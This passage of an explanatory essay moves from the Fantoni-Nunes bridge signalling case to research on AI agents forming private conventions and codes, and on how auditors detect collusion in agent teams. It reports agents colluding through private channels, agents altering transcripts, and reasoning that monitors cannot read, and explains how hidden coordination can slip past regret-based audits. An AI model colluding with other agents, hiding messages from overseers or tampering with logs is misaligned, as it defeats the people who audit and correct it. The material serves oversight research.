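Miguel Angel Canela, an expert for the players, objected that data will always confirm a hypothesis drawn from it. The League answered with the seven matches that Mevius had not used. After it excluded three singletons and a card that changed position, 59 leads remained. All 27 vertical leads came from suits with an unseen high honour, and none of the 32 horizontal leads did. By the same urn calculation, the chance of such a split is about 1 in 48 million billion. The League also found one mismatch among 20 usable leads from the 2013 Bermuda Bowl, a world championship.

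The players' experts also argued that many cards lay at an angle, so classifying them was subjective. One of these experts, Carlo Colombo, used a computer program to measure the angles of 113 cards. Of these, 98 were within 20 degrees of horizontal or vertical, and none was between 40 and 50 degrees. The League accepted the measurements and repeated its calculation using only cards within 10 degrees of horizontal or vertical. The probability of the result was still about 1 in 19 million billion.

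A majority of the panel was not persuaded that the placement was linked to the players' hands. The majority objected that this last calculation used only 69 of 104 leads, and that leaving out diagonal cards could only raise the match rate. It also found the Bermuda Bowl videos too poor for anyone to classify the cards reliably.

These objections don't seem enough to explain the pattern. Hammond's original count included the diagonal cards. Even if all 15 of them counted as failures, along with the eight mismatches in the table, at least 89 of the 112 leads would still fit, compared with about 58 expected by chance. The quality of the Bermuda Bowl videos also doesn't affect the 59 leads from the European Championships.

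### What did it mean?

More than one code can fit the same pattern. Canela offered an alternative in which a card was vertical if the suit contained a king, contained both an ace and a 4, or had five cards without a jack, or if Nunes was leading a singleton. The League replied that Canela's codes gave a partner no useful information and worked differently for the two players.

Greg Lawler, another of the League's experts, put the chance that random placement would match a given code in 82 of 85 leads at less than 10⁻¹⁴. Even if people had tried a million codes before finding this one, the chance that any of them would fit so well by chance was below 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

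That answers the objection about a lucky search, but a rule with enough special clauses can fit almost any record. Testing rules on new data is a better way to choose between them. The high-honour rule fitted all 59 leads from the matches Mevius had not used, and no such test of Canela's alternative appears in the award.

Lawler and Peter Buchen, the League's third statistical expert, acknowledged at the hearing that they might have only part of the code. The League had dropped Woolsey's singleton rule because there were only seven singletons to test it on, and one of them didn't fit. Its first investigation had also covered cards played by the leader's partner, but the later analysis looked only at opening leads. The majority concluded that the true code, if there was one, might be completely different from the League's.

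An observer can understand one signal without understanding the rest, just as someone could learn what red means in the scout game without knowing about a green tile. But the League had accused the players of using a specific code on all their opening leads, so it had to prove that they did.

The majority also thought that the eight mismatches would have misled the partner. But an imperfect signal can still be useful. The leader had an unseen high honour in 40% of the 112 leads overall, but in 89% of the vertical leads and only 5% of the horizontal ones.

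Another dispute concerned Slavinsky leads, a legal system the pair used to show information through their choice of card. The players argued that it counted the jack as a high honour, so it would conflict with a code that did not. The League's bridge expert, Bas Drijver, said the two codes worked extremely well together but couldn't explain how, and the majority sided with the players. In principle, two signals that define high honours differently could tell a partner more than either alone.

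### Did the partner use it?

Even a perfect correlation between card position and honours would be evidence only of what Lowe and colleagues call signalling, not of listening.

The players submitted documents listing 40 hands in which the alleged signal would have told the partner nothing new, and nine in which the partner acted against it. Their bridge expert, Carlos Fernández Sanchiz, studied more than 50 hands. He said that in five of them, even an average player with the alleged information would have played differently from the pair.

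Drijver had called it the best code ever but reviewed only eight to ten hands. He suggested that the pair might sometimes have ignored the signal for bridge reasons or to avoid detection. The majority found Fernández more convincing.

The 40 hands are weak evidence against a code, because a signal that accompanies every opening lead will often repeat what the partner already knows. The hands in which the partner acted against the signal are stronger evidence. But a few striking examples can't prove either side's case, since players make mistakes and may have other reasons for a play. A better test would count how often the partner followed the signal across all the hands in which it should have changed the partner's best play, but the award describes no such count.

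### Was it agreed?

The League had no confession or other direct evidence of an agreement. It argued that both players placed their cards according to the same rule, that the placement conveyed valuable information, and that the players had offered no innocent explanation for the pattern.

Marjolaine Viret, an expert for the players, warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. Hammond's figure of 1 in 675 billion billion is the probability of a match that good if the cards were placed at random, not the probability that the players were innocent. To estimate the probability of innocence, the panel would also need to consider how likely the same pattern was under other explanations, such as an unconscious habit.

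A shared habit of this kind seems less likely than one player's habit, but the statistics can't rule it out. The players could also have had a code without discussing it, as Law 40 recognises. The panel considered a narrower charge, which required them to have arranged a method in advance.

The League also pointed to other accusations. The American Contract Bridge League had punished the players, but the panel found that its case involved a different code, based on noises and the spacing of bidding cards. A German pair who admitted wrongdoing had accused Fantoni and Nunes of cheating, but a majority of the panel dismissed this as hearsay about a different code in 2007.

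### After the ruling

In January 2018, the panel upheld the appeal by a majority and set aside the European ban. It found that the League had failed to prove its case to the required standard, but added that this "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing". It acknowledged that a code is hard to establish when players could use so many possible signs, and said that better data might lead to a different result in future.

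The European Bridge League published that passage in *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018), along with an order that the League pay 80% of the arbitration costs and the players 20%. The Italian federation later lifted its three-year ban on the players, but the American league's expulsion remained in force.

Bridge authorities have also tried to make such signals harder to send. The World Bridge Federation's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) refers to the discovery in 2015 that some world-class players "appeared to have regularly and deliberately ...". It recommends that players handle cards uniformly. The 2017 Laws also require symmetrical card backs, so that turning a card upside down can't convey anything.

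The 2024 revision changed what investigators have to prove. The new text, reproduced in the Queensland Bridge Association's *Law 73* (2024), forbids players to communicate, or try to, by any means other than those the laws allow. It no longer mentions prearranged methods. Law 89 now allows statistical analysis to establish a charge by itself, and says that either of two correlations may be grounds for finding wrongdoing:

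- A player's manner or behaviour correlates with *their own* cards, which suggests that they are sending information.
- A player's unusual choices correlate with *their partner's or an opponent's* cards, which suggests that they are receiving it.

The first correlation can count regardless of what the partner did afterwards. An investigator would therefore not have to show that the partner used the signal, and might not have to show what it meant.

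In its notice, the World Bridge Federation says only that the changes are meant to promote fair and consistent play. In the bridge forum discussion *Change of Laws 73 and 89 per Januay 1st*, sanst (2023) asked how an ordinary club director was supposed to establish a significant correlation. Another player, hrothgar, guessed that the revision was a response to demands that investigators "crack the code" before punishing anyone.

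The new wording might not have changed the outcome for Fantoni and Nunes. It would have removed the need to prove an arrangement, but the majority also rejected the evidence linking their card placement to their hands.

Law 89 doesn't define "statistically significant", which leaves room for false accusations. If investigators tested 20 unrelated mannerisms at the common 5% threshold, an innocent player would have a 64% chance of showing at least one significant correlation. Investigators can reduce this risk by setting a much stricter threshold. Lawler effectively did this by allowing for a million possible codes. They can also test any pattern they find on deals they haven't yet examined.

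## Do AI agents that work together develop conventions outsiders cannot read?

A card's angle has no ordinary meaning, so anyone who suspected the bridge players had to find the code before they could read the signals. Language-model agents usually coordinate by writing in English, which an observer can read from the start. But an agent's partner may still learn more from a message than the observer does.

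Agents can give an ordinary sentence an extra meaning, as bridge players do with a reply of two clubs. They can use shorthand, dropping or replacing words that their partners no longer need. They can also signal through actions, as the scout does. Outsiders can often tell that they are missing something when they see shorthand, but an ordinary sentence with an extra meaning seems complete to them, so they misread it.

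### How groups of agents settle on a name

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language-model agents would form conventions. It used the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

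Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five rounds and listed the letters in a random order. The prompt didn't mention a wider group, and the agents earned nothing for group-wide agreement. Yet the groups settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, and by round 15 with three of them. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

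Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups favoured some over others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. They also measured how many agents it took to overturn a convention. For this test, they filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then made some agents play the other letter every time. The supplement that Ashery and colleagues published with the preprint gives the counts:

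| Model | Agents with no history that chose M | Groups that settled on M | Fixed agents needed to overturn M | Fixed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

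None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. The test could have missed a small preference, but that wouldn't explain the results for Llama 3, whose agents slightly favoured Q at first but whose groups always chose M.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, they favored M. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third round, 56.3% of choices were M, and this lead grew in later rounds.

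So single agents do have the bias, but only once they have a history. Testing each agent with an empty memory would miss it.

The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the convention Q without any pressure. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for language models are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3.

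These conventions were harmless, and the experimenters could see them directly because the agents named letters from a list. The letters carried no private information. An observer could still mistake the agents' goal. Under the choice model used for the scout, ten plays of M would make "likes M" about 45 times as probable as "no preference", even though the agents earned points only for matching.

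Comparing separate runs would reveal this mistake about the scout, because half the runs produce the opposite code. It wouldn't help with the Llama 3 and 3.1 groups, which chose M every time. For these groups, the opening rounds are more useful. Llama 3.1 agents switched letters after 97.3% of first-round mismatches, which an agent that preferred a particular letter would have little reason to do.

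### Shorthand that partners can follow

People who keep talking about the same things tend to shorten what they say. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) give the example of inviting someone to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" and, the next time, just "on the patio".

They trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, to do the same. A speaker described one of four images and a listener had to pick it out. Each image came up several times. The program sampled four descriptions at a time and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that worked.

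The trained speaker then played a game with people using photographs. Over the game, its messages became 41% shorter while its partners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition of an image, people were responding 52% faster. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because they didn't help distinguish two of the pictures.

The shorthand came from training that rewarded both success and brevity, and both rewards were necessary. Messages grew 7% longer over the game when Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, and a simulated listener did little better than chance when they rewarded only brevity. The standard chat version of Gemma, which had neither kind of training, didn't shorten its descriptions and kept changing the wording. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on human conversations also improved models'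 ability to form conventions in such games, even though the models hadn't practised the games.

The people in Vaduguru and colleagues' experiment were partners rather than outsiders, since they had seen the earlier descriptions and the game showed them the correct image after each guess. The experiment didn't test outsiders who saw only the last and shortest messages. Those outsiders might well have struggled, because in similar games between people, meanings become stable within each pair but differ between pairs.

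An agent's partner may also affect how readable their shared language remains. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of language models reshaped artificial languages until they could use them successfully, but the vocabularies sometimes became unlike human ones. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) compared such pairs with 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs of a person and a model. According to a later summary in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), the mixed pairs produced conventions closer to human ones.

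### Invented words

Carmeli and colleagues ran their own experiments with models that can process images. A sender described one of ten images, and a receiver had to identify it. When the sender could use only one word, GPT-4o invented a word for 46% of flags and 64% of scenes made of simple geometric objects. Some invented words, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, have meanings that are easy to guess, but others, such as "blorple" for a flag, do not. When the limit was two words, GPT-4o almost never invented words.

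Nobody had asked for new words, so the pressure of the task produced them. But an invented word doesn't necessarily communicate anything. Pixtral, a smaller model, invented words for 75% of flags, yet the right flag was chosen only 9% of the time, about as often as by random guessing. Qwen2-VL invented none and scored 70%.

Carmeli and colleagues didn't measure how well people understood these spontaneous inventions. They did test people on languages that GPT-4o had created on request. Fifteen participants, who knew nothing of the invented languages, tried to identify flags from its descriptions. A second GPT-4o did the same without knowing that the sender was using a special language:

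| Language the sender used | Limit | People correct | Second GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary English** | Five words | 85% | 97% |
| **Invented to be concise** | One word | 43% | 71% |
| **Invented to be hard for outsiders** | Five words | 31% | 53% |

The drop from 85% to 43% exaggerates the effect of the concise language, because the participants also had four fewer words to go on. The comparison with the last row is fairer, since the limit was the same. But the researchers had asked for an opaque language in that case, so the result shows what GPT-4o could do when asked and doesn't establish that it tends to do this.

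With the sender's dictionary, a receiver running on GPT-4o understood the opaque language 98% of the time. A receiver that ignored the messages would have been right 10% of the time, so the messages did guide its choices. This convention is weaker than those in self-play, because the sender wrote the code and the program gave it to the receiver. An observer with the same dictionary could presumably read the messages too.

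Two copies of a model could sometimes understand each other without sharing a dictionary. When two copies of Pixtral each made up an opaque language for the same photographs, the receiver chose correctly 71% of the time. With the same sender, GPT-4o and Qwen chose correctly only 14% of the time. Similar training probably leads copies of a model to invent similar languages.

An auditor might therefore use a copy of the agents' own model to interpret their messages, but would need to tell the copy that the messages were in code. A third copy of Pixtral, which interpreted the same kind of messages as ordinary English, was right only 12% of the time.

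### When English isn't available

Two different models can also develop a shared code through play. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) gave a sender, GLM-5, strings of four letters drawn from a set of eight. It had to describe each string in a message of 12 symbols, each either g or m. The receiver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to pick the string from a list of eight. Both then learned whether the choice was right.

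A prompt optimiser used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite each player's instructions based on that player's own record, without changing the models' weights. In the resulting code, each letter had its own block of three symbols. For example, "zjvx" became ggm mgm gmm mmm.

With the rewritten instructions, the receiver identified 90.6% of strings that the pair had never used in play. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but an outsider could do better without learning the code, because repeated blocks imply repeated letters. Anand and colleagues calculated that this clue alone would give 58.9% accuracy. They didn't test outside readers, but anyone with access to the players' instructions could have read the code in plain text.

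The agreement is more impressive because the two players were different models, but Opus rewrote both sets of instructions. In both sets, the letters were numbered in the order given and converted to binary, which may reflect Opus's tendencies as much as the players' experience. Those tendencies weren't enough by themselves, since accuracy reached only 45.1% when the players' prompts included no record of recent rounds during optimisation.

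A second game shows that agents may fail to develop a code even when they need one. The strings had three letters drawn from a set of six, and messages had eight symbols. Separate three-symbol blocks would need nine, so they no longer fitted. A different code does fit: treat the string as a number in base 6, then write that number in binary. If k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, then "kbq" is

3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

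which is 10001110 in binary.

The original method achieved at most 11.2% accuracy in this game, where chance is 5%. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, its accuracy rose to 96.8%. The receiver could use the code but had seen too few successful rounds to infer it. They then penalised the sender for giving different strings the same message, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record for longer and trained the sender first. These changes produced a working code in only some runs.

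Such a code would be fairly easy to decode for an observer who could see the strings and knew what type of code to expect. There are 5,760 possible rules of this type. One correctly matched pair of string and message typically leaves 36 of them, two pairs leave 2, and three pairs leave a single rule in 69% of cases. Decoding would be much harder for an observer who didn't know the type of code or couldn't see what the sender was describing.

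### Extra meanings and signals through actions

Outsiders can at least notice odd symbols and invented words. *Despite Instructions* (2026) shows that current frontier agents can also learn to give ordinary-looking messages an extra meaning that their partners understand. The shorthand in Vaduguru and colleagues' work is a mild, open example, in which "the patio" comes to mean one particular patio.

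The evidence that agents develop codes made of actions still comes from games, mostly played by small networks trained from scratch. The Hanabi agents are the clearest example. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), pairs of networks learned a foraging game in which both had to pick up an item at the same time. When the researchers blocked messages, the agents learned to get information by watching each other.

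Pairs of agents that had trained together did well when they could send messages, but an agent could fail when paired with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's language but not its own. So even an observer with a copy of one agent might be unable to use it to interpret that agent's messages.

Language models had less success with action signals in Hayler and colleagues' light game. But they had no earlier rounds to learn from, so we can't tell from this result what they would do with practice.

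### Habits, jargon and unreadable text

Much less evidence comes from agents working outside experiments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days of a social platform where all the users are AI agents. The phrase "my human" appeared in 9.4% of messages, but people can easily understand it. It also may not be a convention in the sense used here, because about 93.5% of comments received no reply, so the agents had little opportunity to adapt to one another. Similar training or instructions could have given them the same phrase.

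Agents that work together for longer have more opportunity to develop a jargon. Blockchain News' *claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* relays a similar remark by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work. The remark is an anecdote and includes no test of whether outsiders found the agents harder to understand or whether the jargon changed what the agents' partners did.

Text can be unreadable without following a shared convention. The software company NashTech quotes a June 2026 report by Anthropic about a model whose reasoning on a card puzzle gradually became incomprehensible during training. The model was reasoning alone, so it had no partner to share a code with.

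Developers also build some channels that save time but that people can't read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes two agents that switched to a sound-based protocol when they detected that they were both machines, and systems in which agents exchange the internal data that a model computes while processing text, instead of the text. Observers can't tell from a team's success at its task what information the agents exchanged.

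## What can an auditor establish about a team of AI agents?

An auditor can ask whether a team's agents coordinated, what signals they used, what goal they pursued and what harm, if any, they caused. The harm depends on what the agents did, not on what they meant, so an auditor can sometimes measure it without decoding their messages. To do so, the auditor must know what the team was supposed to achieve, what it did achieve and what it could have achieved instead.

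### A small example of regret

Suppose three agents have to divide three software tasks between them, one each. The team's score depends on who does what:

| | Fix the bug | Write the tests | Write the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| **Agent B** | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| **Agent C** | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The best division gives A the guide, B the tests and C the bug, for a total of 22 points. But A and B have privately agreed that neither will write the guide, so C has to. A fixes the bug, B writes the tests, and the total falls to 17. The team's regret, the gap between its total and the best one, is 5 points. The auditor can calculate this from the table and the final division, whether A and B reached their agreement in English, in code or through habit.

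The figure doesn't prove that there was an agreement, because a team that divided the tasks at random would have an average regret of 5.3. An auditor can't infer a motive from the figure either, since A and B might dislike writing, want C to look bad, or believe that C needs the practice.

### How Colosseum audits a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing framework based on this kind of calculation. The framework treats the team's work as a joint assignment problem, in which each agent controls some of the choices and an assignment x lists all the agents' choices. The main objective, Fₙ(x), is the score the team is supposed to maximise. The agents exchange messages and then commit to their choices once. Because nothing happens afterwards, the auditor can calculate the score for any other set of choices without running the agents again.

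A coalition is a group of at least two agents that coordinate on a secondary objective, F꜀, which the auditor can't see. Its members behave as though they were maximising

(1 − λ) Fₙ(x) + λ F꜀(x)

where λ is 0 for a loyal agent and 1 for one that ignores the main objective. Suppose that F꜀ gives A and B 10 points if neither writes the guide, and nothing otherwise. The honest division is worth 22(1 − λ) to them and their private one is worth 17(1 − λ) + 10λ, so they prefer the private one once λ is above 1/3. If avoiding the guide were worth only 5 points, λ would have to be above 1/2. The auditor sees the same division in both cases and can't recover either number from it.

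A coalition is *Δ-collusive* if its choices reduce the main score by at least Δ:

Fₙ(x*) − Fₙ(x̃) ≥ Δ

Here x̃ is the assignment that results from the coalition's choices, and x* is the best assignment. Teams of language models often fail to find the best assignment even when honest, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues set x* to the assignment the team produces under normal conditions. If an honest team usually scored 19 in the example above, the coalition would be responsible for a loss of 2 points instead of 5.

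They also calculate how much each agent could have added to its own share of the score by changing only its own choice. *Coalition advantage* is the other agents' average for this figure minus the coalition's average. When it is positive, the coalition's members had less to gain on average, so they did better by their own standards than the other agents did.

Nakamura and colleagues used three settings. In one, based on the Jira system for tracking software work, each agent claims a task, and the team loses points for duplicate claims and poorly matched skills. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while another agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents arrange meetings.

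To compare the agents' actions with their messages, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the agents' conversations and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of those conversations. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67). They agreed less well on two questions about attempts to influence or manipulate other agents (about 0.4), but the people also agreed less with one another on those questions.

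### When talk and action diverged

In the main experiment, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel. In one condition they added no other instructions. In the other they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They ran 19 models and compared each with a control in which everyone used a single public channel:

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
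|---|---|---|
| **Models whose coalition advantage rose** | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| **Models whose collusion rating rose by 1 or more** | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence that agents often start to collude as soon as they can talk privately. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't establish any change in what the agents did. Their conversations did change, with the collusion rating rising by 0.51 on average and an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

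Even that increase may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of a private message in which an agent claims a task, agrees that its partner should take a cheaper one, and suggests that they avoid duplicates. All of this would help the whole team. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

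One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a rise in coalition advantage when the researchers extended its test from 10 random starting points to 50. The average was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call the finding exploratory. They had chosen this model because its first results were high, which probably inflates the estimate.

Some coalitions planned to collude but didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 agents instructed to favour themselves gained little from doing so. To test whether other agents were taking the best tasks first, the researchers let the pair choose before everyone else. This hardly helped, because the pair didn't take the better tasks that were available. In other tests, colluders who claimed authority over their teammates or offered to trade favours sometimes had more than twice their usual regret, because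 both members went for the same task.

The messages showed that these agents were trying to do damage, but an auditor who read nothing else would have overestimated how much they did. An auditor might have missed the attempt by looking only at the results. If the agents had used a private code, a model reading their messages as ordinary English might have found nothing suspicious, but the regret calculation would not have changed.

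### Judging sellers by their prices

Regulators have a similar problem with pricing software. Algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, but courts in the United States have generally required evidence of an express agreement before holding sellers liable. Like the European Bridge League, a regulator may therefore have a suspicious pattern but no proof that anyone arranged it.

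Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging each seller by its conduct alone. A competitive seller cuts its price when that would earn it more, while a seller in a cartel passes up the opportunity. Their measure, calibrated regret, is the average profit the seller could have gained by systematically replacing its prices:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ E[uₜ(σ(p)) − uₜ(p)]

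T is the number of rounds, and uₜ(p) is the profit from charging p in round t while the other sellers' prices stay the same. The rule σ replaces each price with another, as in "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.52". E averages over the prices the algorithm might have chosen at random in that round.

In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per item. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude, they can charge about 0.60 and 0.66, and the first seller makes a profit of 0.171 per buyer instead of 0.160. But with its rival at 0.66, it could make 0.177 by cutting its price to 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006. At the competitive prices, neither seller could gain by changing its price, so both have zero regret.

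Prices that move together don't by themselves count against a seller. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they can raise their prices on the same days without colluding. The test checks only whether each hotel makes good use of the information that its own prices reveal.

A less demanding test, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, isn't enough. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which both sellers pass this test while charging more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds, and both profit from it. The two sellers can't both pass the calibrated test while doing this.

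Hartline and colleagues call the standard in their 2025 paper "consequentialist and not deontological". If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and an honest one, and the honest one runs, the seller passes even if the auditor knows about the coin. They argue that a test based only on observable data has to pass this seller.

The auditor also has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 method therefore required an algorithm to try every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement but makes the assumption least favorable to the seller about prices it never tried, so the seller has to produce enough data to pass the audit. Both methods may need very many transactions.

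A seller that fails the test hasn't necessarily colluded. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test also catches algorithms that make statistical mistakes. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to get and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. The operator of a team of agents could likewise withdraw a team that keeps failing such a test, even if it couldn't prove collusion.

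### What regret misses

A secret agreement produces no regret if it doesn't lower the team's score on the stated objective. Suppose agent C were good at writing and scored 7 on the guide instead of 2. A and B could make the same secret agreement, and the team would still reach the best possible total of 22. The auditor would find no regret, even though A and B had conspired to avoid a task.

In Colosseum's hospital setting, the researchers told some coalitions of agents to enrich themselves. When a coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the whole team's regret was 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. This was about the same as for honest teams, yet the coalition usually had a positive advantage over the other agents. An auditor could detect this by calculating coalition advantage, but would first have to work out which agents belonged to the coalition. In all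 of Nakamura and colleagues' audits, the auditor already knew which agents these were.

Sellers can hide coordination in a similar way. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes sellers who coordinate profitably while each seller's prices, taken separately, look the same as they would under competition. The coordination adds no regret beyond what an honest market would have, so audits based on regret can't distinguish it from competition. Sellers who lawfully rely on the same software or data can leave the same traces as conspirators. The paper suggests using public data to determine how many independent decision-makers the market really has.

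Regret can also mislead an auditor who has the wrong objective. Suppose the table of scores overrates agent A's writing, and A would really score 1 on the guide. The auditor's preferred division would then be worth 16, while the one A and B arranged would be worth 17, the highest total available. The auditor would still calculate a regret of 5 and blame A and B for it. Conversely, if the table left out something important, such as a security check, a team that skipped the check could have a regret of zero.

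An auditor usually doesn't know a seller's cost per item, and Hartline and colleagues' test clears a seller if any plausible cost would explain its prices. In the example with two sellers, the first seller's cost is 0.1, but its price of 0.60 would be a best response if its cost were 0.26. An auditor who thought 0.26 was plausible would therefore find no regret. The 2025 paper reports the same problem in simulations with a common learning algorithm, and recommends investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry before trusting the result.

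### What the agents knew

An auditor needs more than the final choices to answer the other questions, or even to calculate regret reliably. In the Jira setting, each agent's costs are private, so an auditor without a record of them couldn't tell which division was best. The same record would help with motives. If agent A said it left the guide to C because C was a good writer, the auditor could check whether A had any reason to believe this.

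In the scout game, an auditor with a record of where the treasure was could work out both the code and whether the team wanted the treasure found, if they could assume the agents were competent.

These logs have to be out of the agents' reach. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluation group METR found that agents in a July 2026 hacking incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

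### Swapping the agents

An auditor who can replace agents can test whether an advantage depends on a particular partnership. If agent A gains an advantage when B is on the team but loses it when an equally capable agent from another training run replaces B, then A and B probably share something that the replacement lacks. If A keeps the advantage, the auditor learns less, because A may have been acting alone or the replacement may have picked up the same habits from similar training. Most of Colosseum's teams consisted of copies of one model, so the second explanation would be hard to rule out for them.

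The choice of replacement matters a great deal. Chirra and colleagues compared a Hanabi strategy written by Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with a level-4 agent trained by off-belief learning. The two scored about the same with bots trained to imitate people, but Claude Fable's strategy scored 14.87 with the bot that follows written human conventions, while the level-4 agent scored 5.19. An auditor who had tried only the imitation bots would have thought the two were equally easy to work with.

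Blocking a suspected signal can also mislead an auditor, because the agents may switch to a substitute. The Hanabi agents did this when they played a hinted card a turn later.

### Reading internal activity

Auditors of language models can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this may become less useful. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about models doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

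Researchers have therefore built tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. One turns the numbers inside the model under study into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

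Such a tool could help answer the questions that regret leaves open. If the description of a digger's internal activity mentioned site 1 whenever the digger saw a red tile, the auditor could make a good guess at the code. If agent A's internal activity included a plan to leave C with the worst task, that would be evidence of A's purpose.

But the two copies are themselves partners, rewarded in training for understanding each other. In principle they could develop a private convention in which a description helps with the reconstruction but doesn't mean what a human reader would think it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings by independent methods. An auditor should also check findings independently,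 for example by changing the tile and seeing whether both the description and the dig change.

Lindsey writes that the worry about unspoken reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

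### Training agents to rely less on conventions

Developers could make audits easier by training agents to have fewer private signals. Other-Play and the first level of off-belief learning are designed to do this. Developers usually check the result with cross-play between agents from separate runs of the same program. Real agents may come from companies that each wrote their own version of a method, so it also matters whether agents that agree across runs would agree across versions.

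Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as the network's type and depth, the learning-rate schedule and the method of setting initial weights. They trained eight agents with each version and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. Among the remaining versions, agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

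The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is possible. Also, a single research team chose all the variations, and independent companies might differ in ways it didn't consider. Still, the result is good evidence that ordinary cross-play isn't badly misleading about small programming choices, at least for this method and game.

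Cross-play is a weaker test of whether an *outsider* can understand the agents. The Hanabi agents trained with a strong reward for randomness played almost perfectly with partners from other runs but very badly with that same bot. An auditor might find their play just as hard to follow.

Giving up conventions also makes teams less effective. Without a code, the scout and digger miss the treasure in 30% of rounds, and level-1 agents from off-belief learning score about three points less in two-player Hanabi than level-4 agents. A developer might accept this loss in a hospital but not in a competitive business. The effect of the training also might not last, because a team could develop new conventions after the developer had finished testing it. The language models in the naming game settled on a shared letter within a few rounds, with no change to their weights.

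### Requiring disclosure

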